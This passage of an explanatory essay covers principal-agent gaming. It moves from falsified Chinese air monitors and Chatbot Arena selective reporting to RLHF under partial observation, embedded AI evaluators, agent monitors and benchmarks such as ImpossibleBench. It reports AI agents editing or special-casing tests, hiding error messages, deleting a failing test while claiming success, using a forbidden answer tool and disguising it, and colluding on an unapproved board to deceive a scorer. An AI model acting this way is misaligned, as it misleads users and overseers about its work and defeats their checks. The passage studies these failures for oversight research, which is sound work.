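A more direct remedy is to remove local officials' control over the readings. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examines China's automation of air monitoring, which took place on different days in different cities. Air quality should not change suddenly on the day a city automates, so a jump in the readings suggests that the earlier ones were wrong.

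Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. A reading of 100 from an automated station would have been about 74 under the old system. Greenstone and colleagues report in the working-paper version that underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in more polluted ones.

New equipment might measure differently from old equipment even if everyone is honest, so falsification may not explain all of the 35 per cent. But the false readings do seem to have misled residents. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which they might have bought sooner had they known how bad the air was.

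Gaming continued after monitoring was automated. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that a common trick was to spray water near the sensors, which lowers the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. They sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low and put it back when the readings rose.

In 2016 the central government hired six private firms to run nearly all the national stations. It chose and paid the firms itself so that cities would have no influence over them. But cities could still hire the same firms for other work. After the reform, the probability that a city gave a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent.

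Two findings by Fisman and colleagues suggest that firms already working in a city won more business there through collusion, not just for ordinary reasons. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to expect promotion, which depended partly on air quality. After a city signed such a contract, pollution fell according to the monitoring stations but not according to satellites. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion in these cities undid between 65 and 130 per cent of what the reform had achieved.

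So paying inspectors from a central fund does not make them independent if the agent can reward them in other ways.

### The best of ten private tests

AI developers often choose which results to show. On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers could test many private variants there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

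Suppose a developer tests 10 equally good models, each with a true score of 1,200, and luck in the voting adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one of them will score 1,200 on average. But the expected value of the largest of *n* independent errors, in standard deviations, is

E(*n*) = ∫ *n* *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. For *n* = 10 this is about 1.54, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1,215. A competitor that tests one model with a true score of 1,210 will rank below it more often than not, despite having the better model.

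The advantage grows slowly with the number of models tested, from about 0.56 standard deviations for two to 2.0 for 27 and 2.5 for 100. Measured in points, it shrinks as the site collects more votes per model, because the error gets smaller.

In practice, variants differ in quality, and developers have good reason to release the best one. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner of 10 will score about 22 points above the average variant. About half of that lead is real and half is luck. Private testing therefore helps a developer choose a model, but the winning score overstates that model's quality. The developer could remove the luck from the published score by picking a model with one set of votes and scoring it with a fresh set. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site stop developers from withdrawing scores and limit how many variants they can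 test privately.

### What auditors of AI developers can see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. Evaluators with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings and retrain it, which helps them find failures that ordinary questions miss. Outside-the-box access, as the paper calls it, lets them see how the company built the model, including its code, data and internal test results.

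Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. These risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which questioning the finished model would not reveal.

In autumn 2026, two leading developers began giving outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees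 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information could help people misuse its models and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators who can see this material can tell the public their conclusions.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was compatible with Anthropic's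 best estimate, but readers could not tell how close to two that estimate was. Much of the evidence behind METR's own conclusions also remained private.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
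- METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests during a six-week visit, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The evaluators can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but only what they and OpenAI agree each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access".

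*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes the terms on what Apollo may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

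Critics object that the pilot falls short of what OpenAI promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot "appears much more restrictive", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the pilot and considers the evaluators credible.

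The need for secrecy is a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they see. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to give auditors deep access with little risk of leaks, and evaluators who work on a company's premises already accept some of them. Redactions also make a report harder to assess, because readers cannot tell whether a missing passage protected a trade secret or hid a weak argument. Apollo's right to explain what it could not see or publish helps with this, and Casper and colleagues argue that audit results are hard to interpret without such information.

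The companies also still choose their inspectors, and sometimes pay them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

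This resembles Gujarat's old system, but the results are not necessarily as bad. In Gujarat, dozens of little-known firms competed to sell cheap reports that hardly anyone read. Only a few organisations can evaluate advanced AI models, and each would lose a valuable reputation if it were caught covering up a danger. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but note that recent American history suggests these incentives are not enough without a regulator. OpenAI's four evaluators also work on mostly different questions, so they may not notice each other's mistakes. A back-check would require another evaluator, preferably one the company had not chosen, to repeat part of the work with the same access.

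## Training an AI on feedback from people who see only part

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The developers then added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the raters to judge depth.

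The video showed the raters where the hand was on the screen but not how far away it was, so they guessed that a hand in front of the object was holding it. This guess is an example of the fifth condition, that the overseer does not fully discount the measure for what she cannot see. If the raters had assumed that every such hand was empty, they would not have rewarded hovering, but they would not have rewarded a real grasp seen from the same angle either.

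RLHF, the training method behind this experiment, fits a reward model to the raters' choices so far, then uses reinforcement learning to train the agent to earn more of that reward. This produces new behaviour for the raters to compare. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent practised for about 70 hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) needed feedback on only about 0.1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its surroundings. The reward model has to score the rest, so a mistaken guess by the raters can affect far more behaviour than they watch.

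### What the reward model learns

ChatGPT users can rate an answer without seeing the web pages the model read to produce it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened.

In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, and can then stop or try to install a second package that needs the driver. It can also keep an error message out of the log. With the paper's rewards, and a penalty of one point for hiding a failure, there are four possible outcomes:

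| What happens after the driver is in | True return | What the log shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent stops | 1 | Driver installed |
| The second package installs | 11 | Both installed |
| It fails and the error appears | −4 | Driver installed, then an error |
| It fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | Driver installed |

Write *s* for everything that happens in a run, G(*s*) for its true return and O(*s*) for the log. Two of these runs leave the same log, so the rater has to guess between them. Her belief B(*s* | *o*) is the probability she gives to run *s* after seeing log *o*. If she thinks a log that mentions only the driver is equally likely to mean that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure, that log is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2 to her. In general, a run looks as good as the average of all the runs she thinks it might be:

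G_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s′* | O(*s*)) G(*s′*), summed over all runs *s′*.

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator usually prefers the log that looks better, but sometimes picks the other one. She picks log *o* over log *o′* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where *d* is how much better *o* looks than *o′* and β measures how reliably she chooses. With β = 1, she prefers the log with the hidden error (−2) to the one with the visible error (−4) about 88 per cent of the time. If she could see what had happened, she would prefer it only 27 per cent of the time.

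The standard RLHF algorithm treats the evaluator's choices as if she had seen everything. Because she prefers the run that hides a failure 88 per cent of the time, the algorithm calculates that hiding the failure is worth two points more than showing it, when it is really worth one point less. Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs for every run, up to a constant that does not affect training.

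A *policy* π is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The developers want a high J(π), the average of G over the runs the policy produces. Training instead maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs, so it favours whatever looks best to someone with the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

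### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can be wrong about a run in either direction. Lang and colleagues define

- the overestimation error, E⁺(*s*) = max(0, G_obs(*s*) − G(*s*)), which is how much better the run looks than it is;
- the underestimation error, E⁻(*s*) = max(0, G(*s*) − G_obs(*s*)), which is how much worse it looks than it is.

E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the runs that a policy π produces. The paper uses them to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy π′.

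A policy π shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another policy π′ if it makes the rater overestimate more and looks better as a result: E⁺(π) > E⁺(π′) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π′). Hiding the error message is an example.

A policy π shows *overjustification* relative to another policy π′ if it makes the rater underestimate less but gets worse results: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π′) and J(π) < J(π′). Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser going through last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan what to do next.

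Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything or to know that the rater is mistaken.

The main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Under that assumption, a policy that looks optimal but is not must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy that does not look optimal.

The proof is short. A run cannot look both better and worse than it is, so one of its two errors is always zero, and E⁺(*s*) − E⁻(*s*) = G_obs(*s*) − G(*s*). Averaging over runs gives

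E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

The policy that only looks optimal has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal one, so its J_obs − J is larger. Since E⁺ − E⁻ equals J_obs − J, its E⁺ must be higher or its E⁻ must be lower. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

The theorem does not establish how much the goal suffers, which could be very little. People can also overestimate a good policy. Lang and colleagues give an example in which the best available action looks even better than it is.

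### How suspicious the rater must be

Suppose the second package installs successfully half the time. Write *h* for the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver. The agent has three policies to choose from:

| Policy after installing the driver | True value | How it looks if h = 0.5 | How it looks if h = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
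| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try, and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

A rater who thinks there is an even chance that the agent is hiding errors trains it to hide them, but one who puts the probability at 0.9 trains it to show them, which is the best policy.

A failure can leave either a log with a visible error, which the rater values at −4, or a log that mentions only the driver. She values the second log at (1 − *h*) × 1 + *h* × (−5), or 1 − 6*h*, where *h* is the probability she gives to a missing message meaning a hidden failure. This drops below −4 when *h* is greater than 5/6, so the agent gains from hiding failures unless she is at least 83 per cent sure that a missing message means one. If hiding a failure subtracts *r* points instead of one, the threshold is 5/(5 + *r*), so a rater who minds hidden errors more can deter hiding with less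 suspicion. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in a simulation of this example, the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

Making the rater more suspicious does not always help. If the package installs only one time in ten, trying and showing any error is worth −2.5 on average, and the agent should stop. But a rater with a suspicion of 0.9 values stopping at −4.4, because she takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail just to show her the error, a behavior called overjustification. Lang and colleagues prove that when the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the best policy.

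A second example reverses the roles of silence and detail. The agent has installed Python and can try to add another package. By default, the log now shows errors but not successes, so a short log means either that the package installed or that the agent never tried. The agent can also produce a long, detailed log, which proves success but annoys the user. Taking stopping as zero, a success is worth 5, a failure −1, and a success with a detailed log 4. The rater's *trust* is the probability she gives to a success when she sees a short log. If half of the attempts succeed:

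| Policy after installing Python | True value | How it looks if trust is 0.1 | How it looks if trust is 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Try, with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Try, with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When the rater's trust is below 0.3, the agent learns to fill the log with detail she does not want. Above that level, it learns to stop without trying, because stopping leaves the same short log as a success and carries no risk of a visible failure. It never learns the best policy, which is to try with the default log.

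In another of the paper's examples, the problem arises whatever the raters believe. An agent can press button A, B or C. A and B are worth nothing. C is worth 10 when it works, but one time in ten it does only what A does, so it is worth 9 on average. When C works, it leaves the same record as B. If raters score that record higher than A's, the agent presses B, which produces it every time. If they score A's record higher, the agent presses A. No way of scoring the records makes the agent prefer C to both A and B.

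### A rater who knows what the agent does

The analysis so far assumes that the rater's belief stays fixed while the agent learns to exploit it. A cleverer rater might take the agent's behaviour into account. If she knew that the agent always tries to install the second package and hides every failure, she would take a log that mentions only the driver as proof that the second installation failed. She would then value the policy of hiding errors at ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3, which is its true value, and would prefer the policy of showing them, which is worth 3.5.

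Lang and colleagues prove in general that if the rater knows the policy, understands the environment and reasons perfectly, then J_obs = J and training optimizes for the true goal. This holds even if she sees nothing, because she could calculate how well the policy does on average. Partial observation therefore makes RLHF go wrong only if the rater is mistaken about what she cannot see, as the fifth condition requires.

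Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it is hard to see how a rater could meet its requirements. The policy keeps changing in response to her ratings, so she would have to know the result of each round of training before she rated it. Real raters' beliefs are also easy to influence. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people with different beliefs about what the agent could do changed which behaviours they preferred.

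The developers might do better to correct for the rater's guesses afterwards than to try to change them. If they know exactly what she saw and what she believes, they could look for a return function that explains her ratings given those beliefs, instead of assuming that she saw everything.

But her ratings may not contain enough information to identify the true return function. In the installation example, a success leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Both kinds of success are really worth 11. If the rater thinks them equally likely, her ratings depend only on their average value. A return function that gives 21 to a success with error messages off and 1 to a success with them on would therefore produce the same ratings in every comparison. An agent trained on that function would learn to hide errors.

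Lang and colleagues' ambiguity theorem describes precisely what the ratings leave open. Treat B as an operation that turns true returns into the rater's expected returns for each log. Its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that cancels out in her expectations. Let Γ be the operation that adds up the rewards of individual states to give the return of a whole run, so that its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some set of rewards could produce. The ratings then determine G only up to a constant and anything in

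ker B ∩ im Γ.

If this intersection contains only zero, as in the Python example, the ratings determine everything that matters for training. In the graphics-driver example, the intersection also contains nonzero changes, including the one that adds 10 to one kind of success and subtracts 10 from the other.

The paper tests the correction with a simulated rater whose beliefs the algorithm knows exactly:

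| Case | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the rater's view | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver, half succeed, h = 0.5 | Try and hide errors | Try and hide errors | Try and show errors |
| Driver, one in ten succeeds, h = 0.9 | Try and show errors | Stop | Stop |
| Python, trust 0.9 | Stop | Try with the default log | Try with the default log |
| Python, trust 0.1 | Try with a detailed log | Try with the default log | Try with the default log |

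Modelling the rater's view restored the best policy in three cases out of four. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck, because the ratings in the one-in-ten case are ambiguous too, and the algorithm could equally have arrived at a bad return function. The theory predicts only the two Python successes. In principle, the correction can even make things worse, because some return functions that fit the ratings lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

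Developers would need a fairly good account of what the rater thinks happened behind every log, but it would not have to be perfect. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler method, training the reward model on only what the rater saw, for cases where the model can interpret that evidence no better than she can. The model would then at least not attribute her approval to events she knew nothing about. Asking the system what happened would also help, if developers could be sure of an honest answer.

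### What the model leaves out

The rater in this theory chooses according to a precise formula and assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. Real people, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge, think about a few features that matter to them, such as whether the program runs. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds the exact optimum. Lang and colleagues argue that assuming perfect choice is optimistic, so the problems should be at least as bad in practice. This is plausible for tired or careless raters, but a real rater can also get suspicious, open the program and check, which the rater in the model cannot do.

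The model also assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, not directly on what the agent does. Lang and colleagues mention a future system that manages someone's savings and falsely says they are growing. Such a system could influence the rater's beliefs much more directly than one that leaves a line out of a log.

Finally, the model fixes the value of a run when the interaction ends. *RLHS* (2025) addresses a separate problem, in which people approve of advice because they mispredict what will happen when they act on it. Someone can make that mistake even after seeing everything the assistant did.

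### Raters with three minutes

A rater who has the full record but no time to read it is in much the same position as one who has only part of it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, which used 45 human raters.

On a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. On a programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

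The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated human judgements of similar arguments, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

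After training, raters approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The raters became worse at their job:

| Task | Wrong judgements before RLHF | Wrong judgements after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
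| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In one of the reading settings, raters were less accurate than chance. They had not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

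### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training received a shortened passage, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to determine the answer. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

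In terms of the five conditions, the model had no way to make a real improvement. It could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have detected one, so training could only reward more persuasive arguments.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward during training, from 49 to 72 per cent, and the gaming disappeared. When they kept the newer model but removed part of the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they did not again see reward rise as accuracy fell. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but the original result also seems to have depended on the older model or on how the researchers prompted it.

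Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings, the one with the general reward model, and did not repeat the study with human raters. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how often ordinary training does so.

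*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They also say that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, though they accept that leading developers may have enough computing power to avoid this.

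The reply is reasonable for the reward model but weaker for the model in training. A hurried rater who skims a passage still sees some of it, and the raters in the study had all of it. A rater's hurry also doesn't explain why the model should be unable to read the passage. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce answers that mislead real people when neither the model nor its judge can tell what is right, but it is poor evidence about a capable model that has read the passage and can score well by being correct.

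### Tests on newer models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF and found a systematic shift towards indifference to truth. It measured this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which are small and old by now.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, built directly on Lang and colleagues' theory and tested newer, though still small, models. In one task, an agent answered questions by searching for information. It also had a tool that gave access to the correct answers, which it was forbidden to use. The training rewarded only the final result, so whoever set the reward could not see how the agent had got there:

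| Model | Used the forbidden tool before training | After training | Used it and presented the result as an ordinary search, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 5.2% |

All three models learned to cheat almost every time, and none still answered questions correctly without cheating. But they disguised the cheating in only a minority of cases, probably because their score was the same whether or not they admitted using the tool. The result is strong evidence that models learn to exploit what the overseer cannot see, but much weaker evidence that training teaches them to deceive.

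According to the paper's summary, training for task success pushed deception to nearly 100 per cent in every task, but the paper's figures for the other two tasks do not show this. In a role-playing task where agents had something to confess, deception rose from 88 to 93 per cent for Gemma but fell from 81 to 77 per cent for the smaller Qwen model and from 69 to 31 per cent for the larger one. In a shopping task, all three models used forbidden tools less often after training.

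Li and colleagues stopped the cheating in the search task by adding a monitor that read the agent's full record and was trained alongside the agent. Access to the record was not enough on its own, since the same monitor without that training left forbidden use at 48, 97 and 25 per cent for the three models.

The rewards in these tests came from automatic scores rather than people, so no rater's beliefs were involved. The tests are closer to the parcel depot case, where the supervisor pays according to the count.

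A model can also form beliefs about whoever is judging it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader. Some believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task although the organisation's leaders demanded honesty, and others believed the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy broke an explicit promise or falsified a log. The belief made little difference early in reinforcement learning but a much larger one late in training, on both tasks, when the model's honesty seemed to depend much more on whether it expected the grader to reward honesty.

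Penalties for bad behaviour may not solve the problem either, because an agent can avoid them by hiding what it did. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models agents that face tasks they cannot solve. Their best action depends on the chance that someone detects concealed cheating and the reward for a correct report. That reward can be smaller when there are more monitors.

The installation example works the same way. An agent that shows an error scores −4, so hiding a failure scores better unless the rater is at least 83 per cent suspicious. If the developers added two points for every error the agent showed, hiding would stop scoring better once the rater was 50 per cent suspicious. But the bonus would also give the agent more incentive to attempt installations that are likely to fail.

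## Monitoring AI agents at work

An AI agent that repairs a program may edit files, run commands and test the result many times before it reports back, and few users follow every step. Developers now commonly have a second AI model, called a *monitor*, review the work, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The monitor takes over part of the overseer's job, so any part of the work missing from the records it reads goes unobserved.

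### What each record leaves out

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes a user who asked an agent to update a program's integration tests, which check that its parts work together. The agent deleted one test that it had failed to convert, then reported "Integration Tests Converted". What a monitor could have learned depends on which record it read:

| Record | What it would show here | What it leaves out |
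| --- | --- | --- |
| Final output | A summary listing the tests as converted | The missing test |
| Test results | No failure from the deleted test | Any fault that only the deleted test would have caught |
| Action log | The deletion | The agent's reason for it |
| Written reasoning | A note that the agent removed a failing test | Any thinking the agent did not write down |

A monitor with only the summary and the test results would probably have passed the work. This is a small case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, because the user ends up thinking the work is better than it is. A monitor with the action log could have caught the deletion, if it noticed one missing test among all the other changes.

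The written reasoning was the most useful record in this case, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing anything down. AISI's researchers measured how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take up to about six minutes.

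This means that the written reasoning a monitor reads may not contain all the thinking behind an action, though it does not show that the model hides anything. Training an agent against a monitor can make matters worse by teaching the agent to hide misconduct rather than avoid it.

### The visible-hidden gap

Developers check a program by running it on small cases with known answers. If they let the agent see some of these tests while it works and keep others back, the withheld tests act as a second measure. The *visible-hidden gap* is

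gap = share of visible tests passed − share of withheld tests passed.

Suppose an agent's program passes all 20 visible tests but only 12 of 30 withheld ones, a gap of 60 percentage points (100% − 40%). The program might recognise the visible tests and return stored answers, or the agent might have made an honest mistake.

Luck is a poor explanation for the 60-point gap in pass rates if the developers divided the tests at random and the failures are independent. The program failed 18 of the 50 tests, and the chance that all 18 would fall among the 30 withheld is about one in 209,000. But one mistake often causes many failures. If the agent misunderstood how the program should handle dates, and all 18 failed tests involve dates, that single error would produce the gap just because the developers had withheld those tests.

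The withheld tests may also be harder, or check requirements that nobody told the agent about. Developers can estimate how much this matters by having the agent do the same task without seeing any tests. If it then passes 80 per cent of the first set and 50 per cent of the withheld set, 30 points of the original gap come from differences between the two sets. The other 30 come from letting the agent see the first set, but not all of those points are due to gaming, because a visible test can help an honest agent understand what the user wants.

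An agent can also cheat without creating a gap between its scores on the visible and withheld tests. The US standards agency NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test task with information it was not meant to have and would not have in the real setting. For example, an agent that copies the official repair from the internet will pass both sets of tests.

### Tasks with no honest solution

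*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of these difficulties by giving agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. It includes two impossible versions of each of 349 repairs to real open-source software and 103 self-contained puzzles. One version changes a single expected answer, so that a test might require 5 where the instructions specify 4. The other keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory copy, so that to pass, the program would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

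The agents could read and edit the tests, and they got feedback when they failed. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that followed these instructions would never pass, so the pass rate measured how often agents cheated.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the software repairs with one changed answer and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent of the repairs with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent. Agents gamed the puzzles less often, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of those with one changed answer.

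The Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, while the OpenAI models used a wider range of methods. Some of the OpenAI models' programs detected a test and returned the expected answer. Others counted how many times a test had called them and changed their answer on the second call. In one case, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text.

Cheating on the repairs depended heavily on what the agents could see and do:

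| What the researchers changed | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Hid the tests | Cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the ordinary, possible tasks |
| Let agents read the tests but not edit them | Edits to the tests no longer worked, but other tricks did |
| Allowed repeated attempts with feedback | Average cheating on contradictory repairs rose from 33% to 38% |
| Let agents stop and call for a human | Cheating on contradictory repairs fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1 |

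Hiding the tests removes the third of the five conditions, because the agent can't find out what the overseer checks. The option to stop weakens the fourth by giving the agent an easy alternative to cheating. Stricter instructions also cut GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory puzzles from 92 per cent to 1 per cent.

The 76 per cent figure shows what GPT-5 tended to do when the measure and the goal conflicted. It does not estimate how often GPT-5 cheated on ordinary work, because honest work could not pass these tests. Not every pass was cheating. When agents could not see the tests, most of the few passes seemed to come from agents writing programs flexible enough to handle unexpected tests.

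Zhong and colleagues also used two Claude models as monitors to read the records of cheating runs. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on the repairs.

In one case that a monitor missed, the task was to stop a program from using two outdated option names, but an altered test required the program to prefer an old name to the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 passed the test and explained that it was preserving compatibility with older code, and the monitor accepted this explanation. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

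### Agents that know which tests count

*ImpossibleBench* varied what agents could see of the tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments, with six leading models and 20,111 agents, to study agents that knew how their work would be judged and could see each other's submissions. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything.

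Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Some of them may have taken its acceptance as a statement of what the task required, much as GPT-5 seems to have done under the looser instructions in *ImpossibleBench*. That explanation is less plausible for agents that saw a cheat marked as rejected, and most of those agents copied it too.

The cheating also carried over to a different problem, which had no earlier submissions to copy. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. So a monitor that catches a cheat may not stop other agents from cheating if they have already seen how it works.

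*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar case from July 2026, this time outside a planned experiment. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Cheating rates in current models

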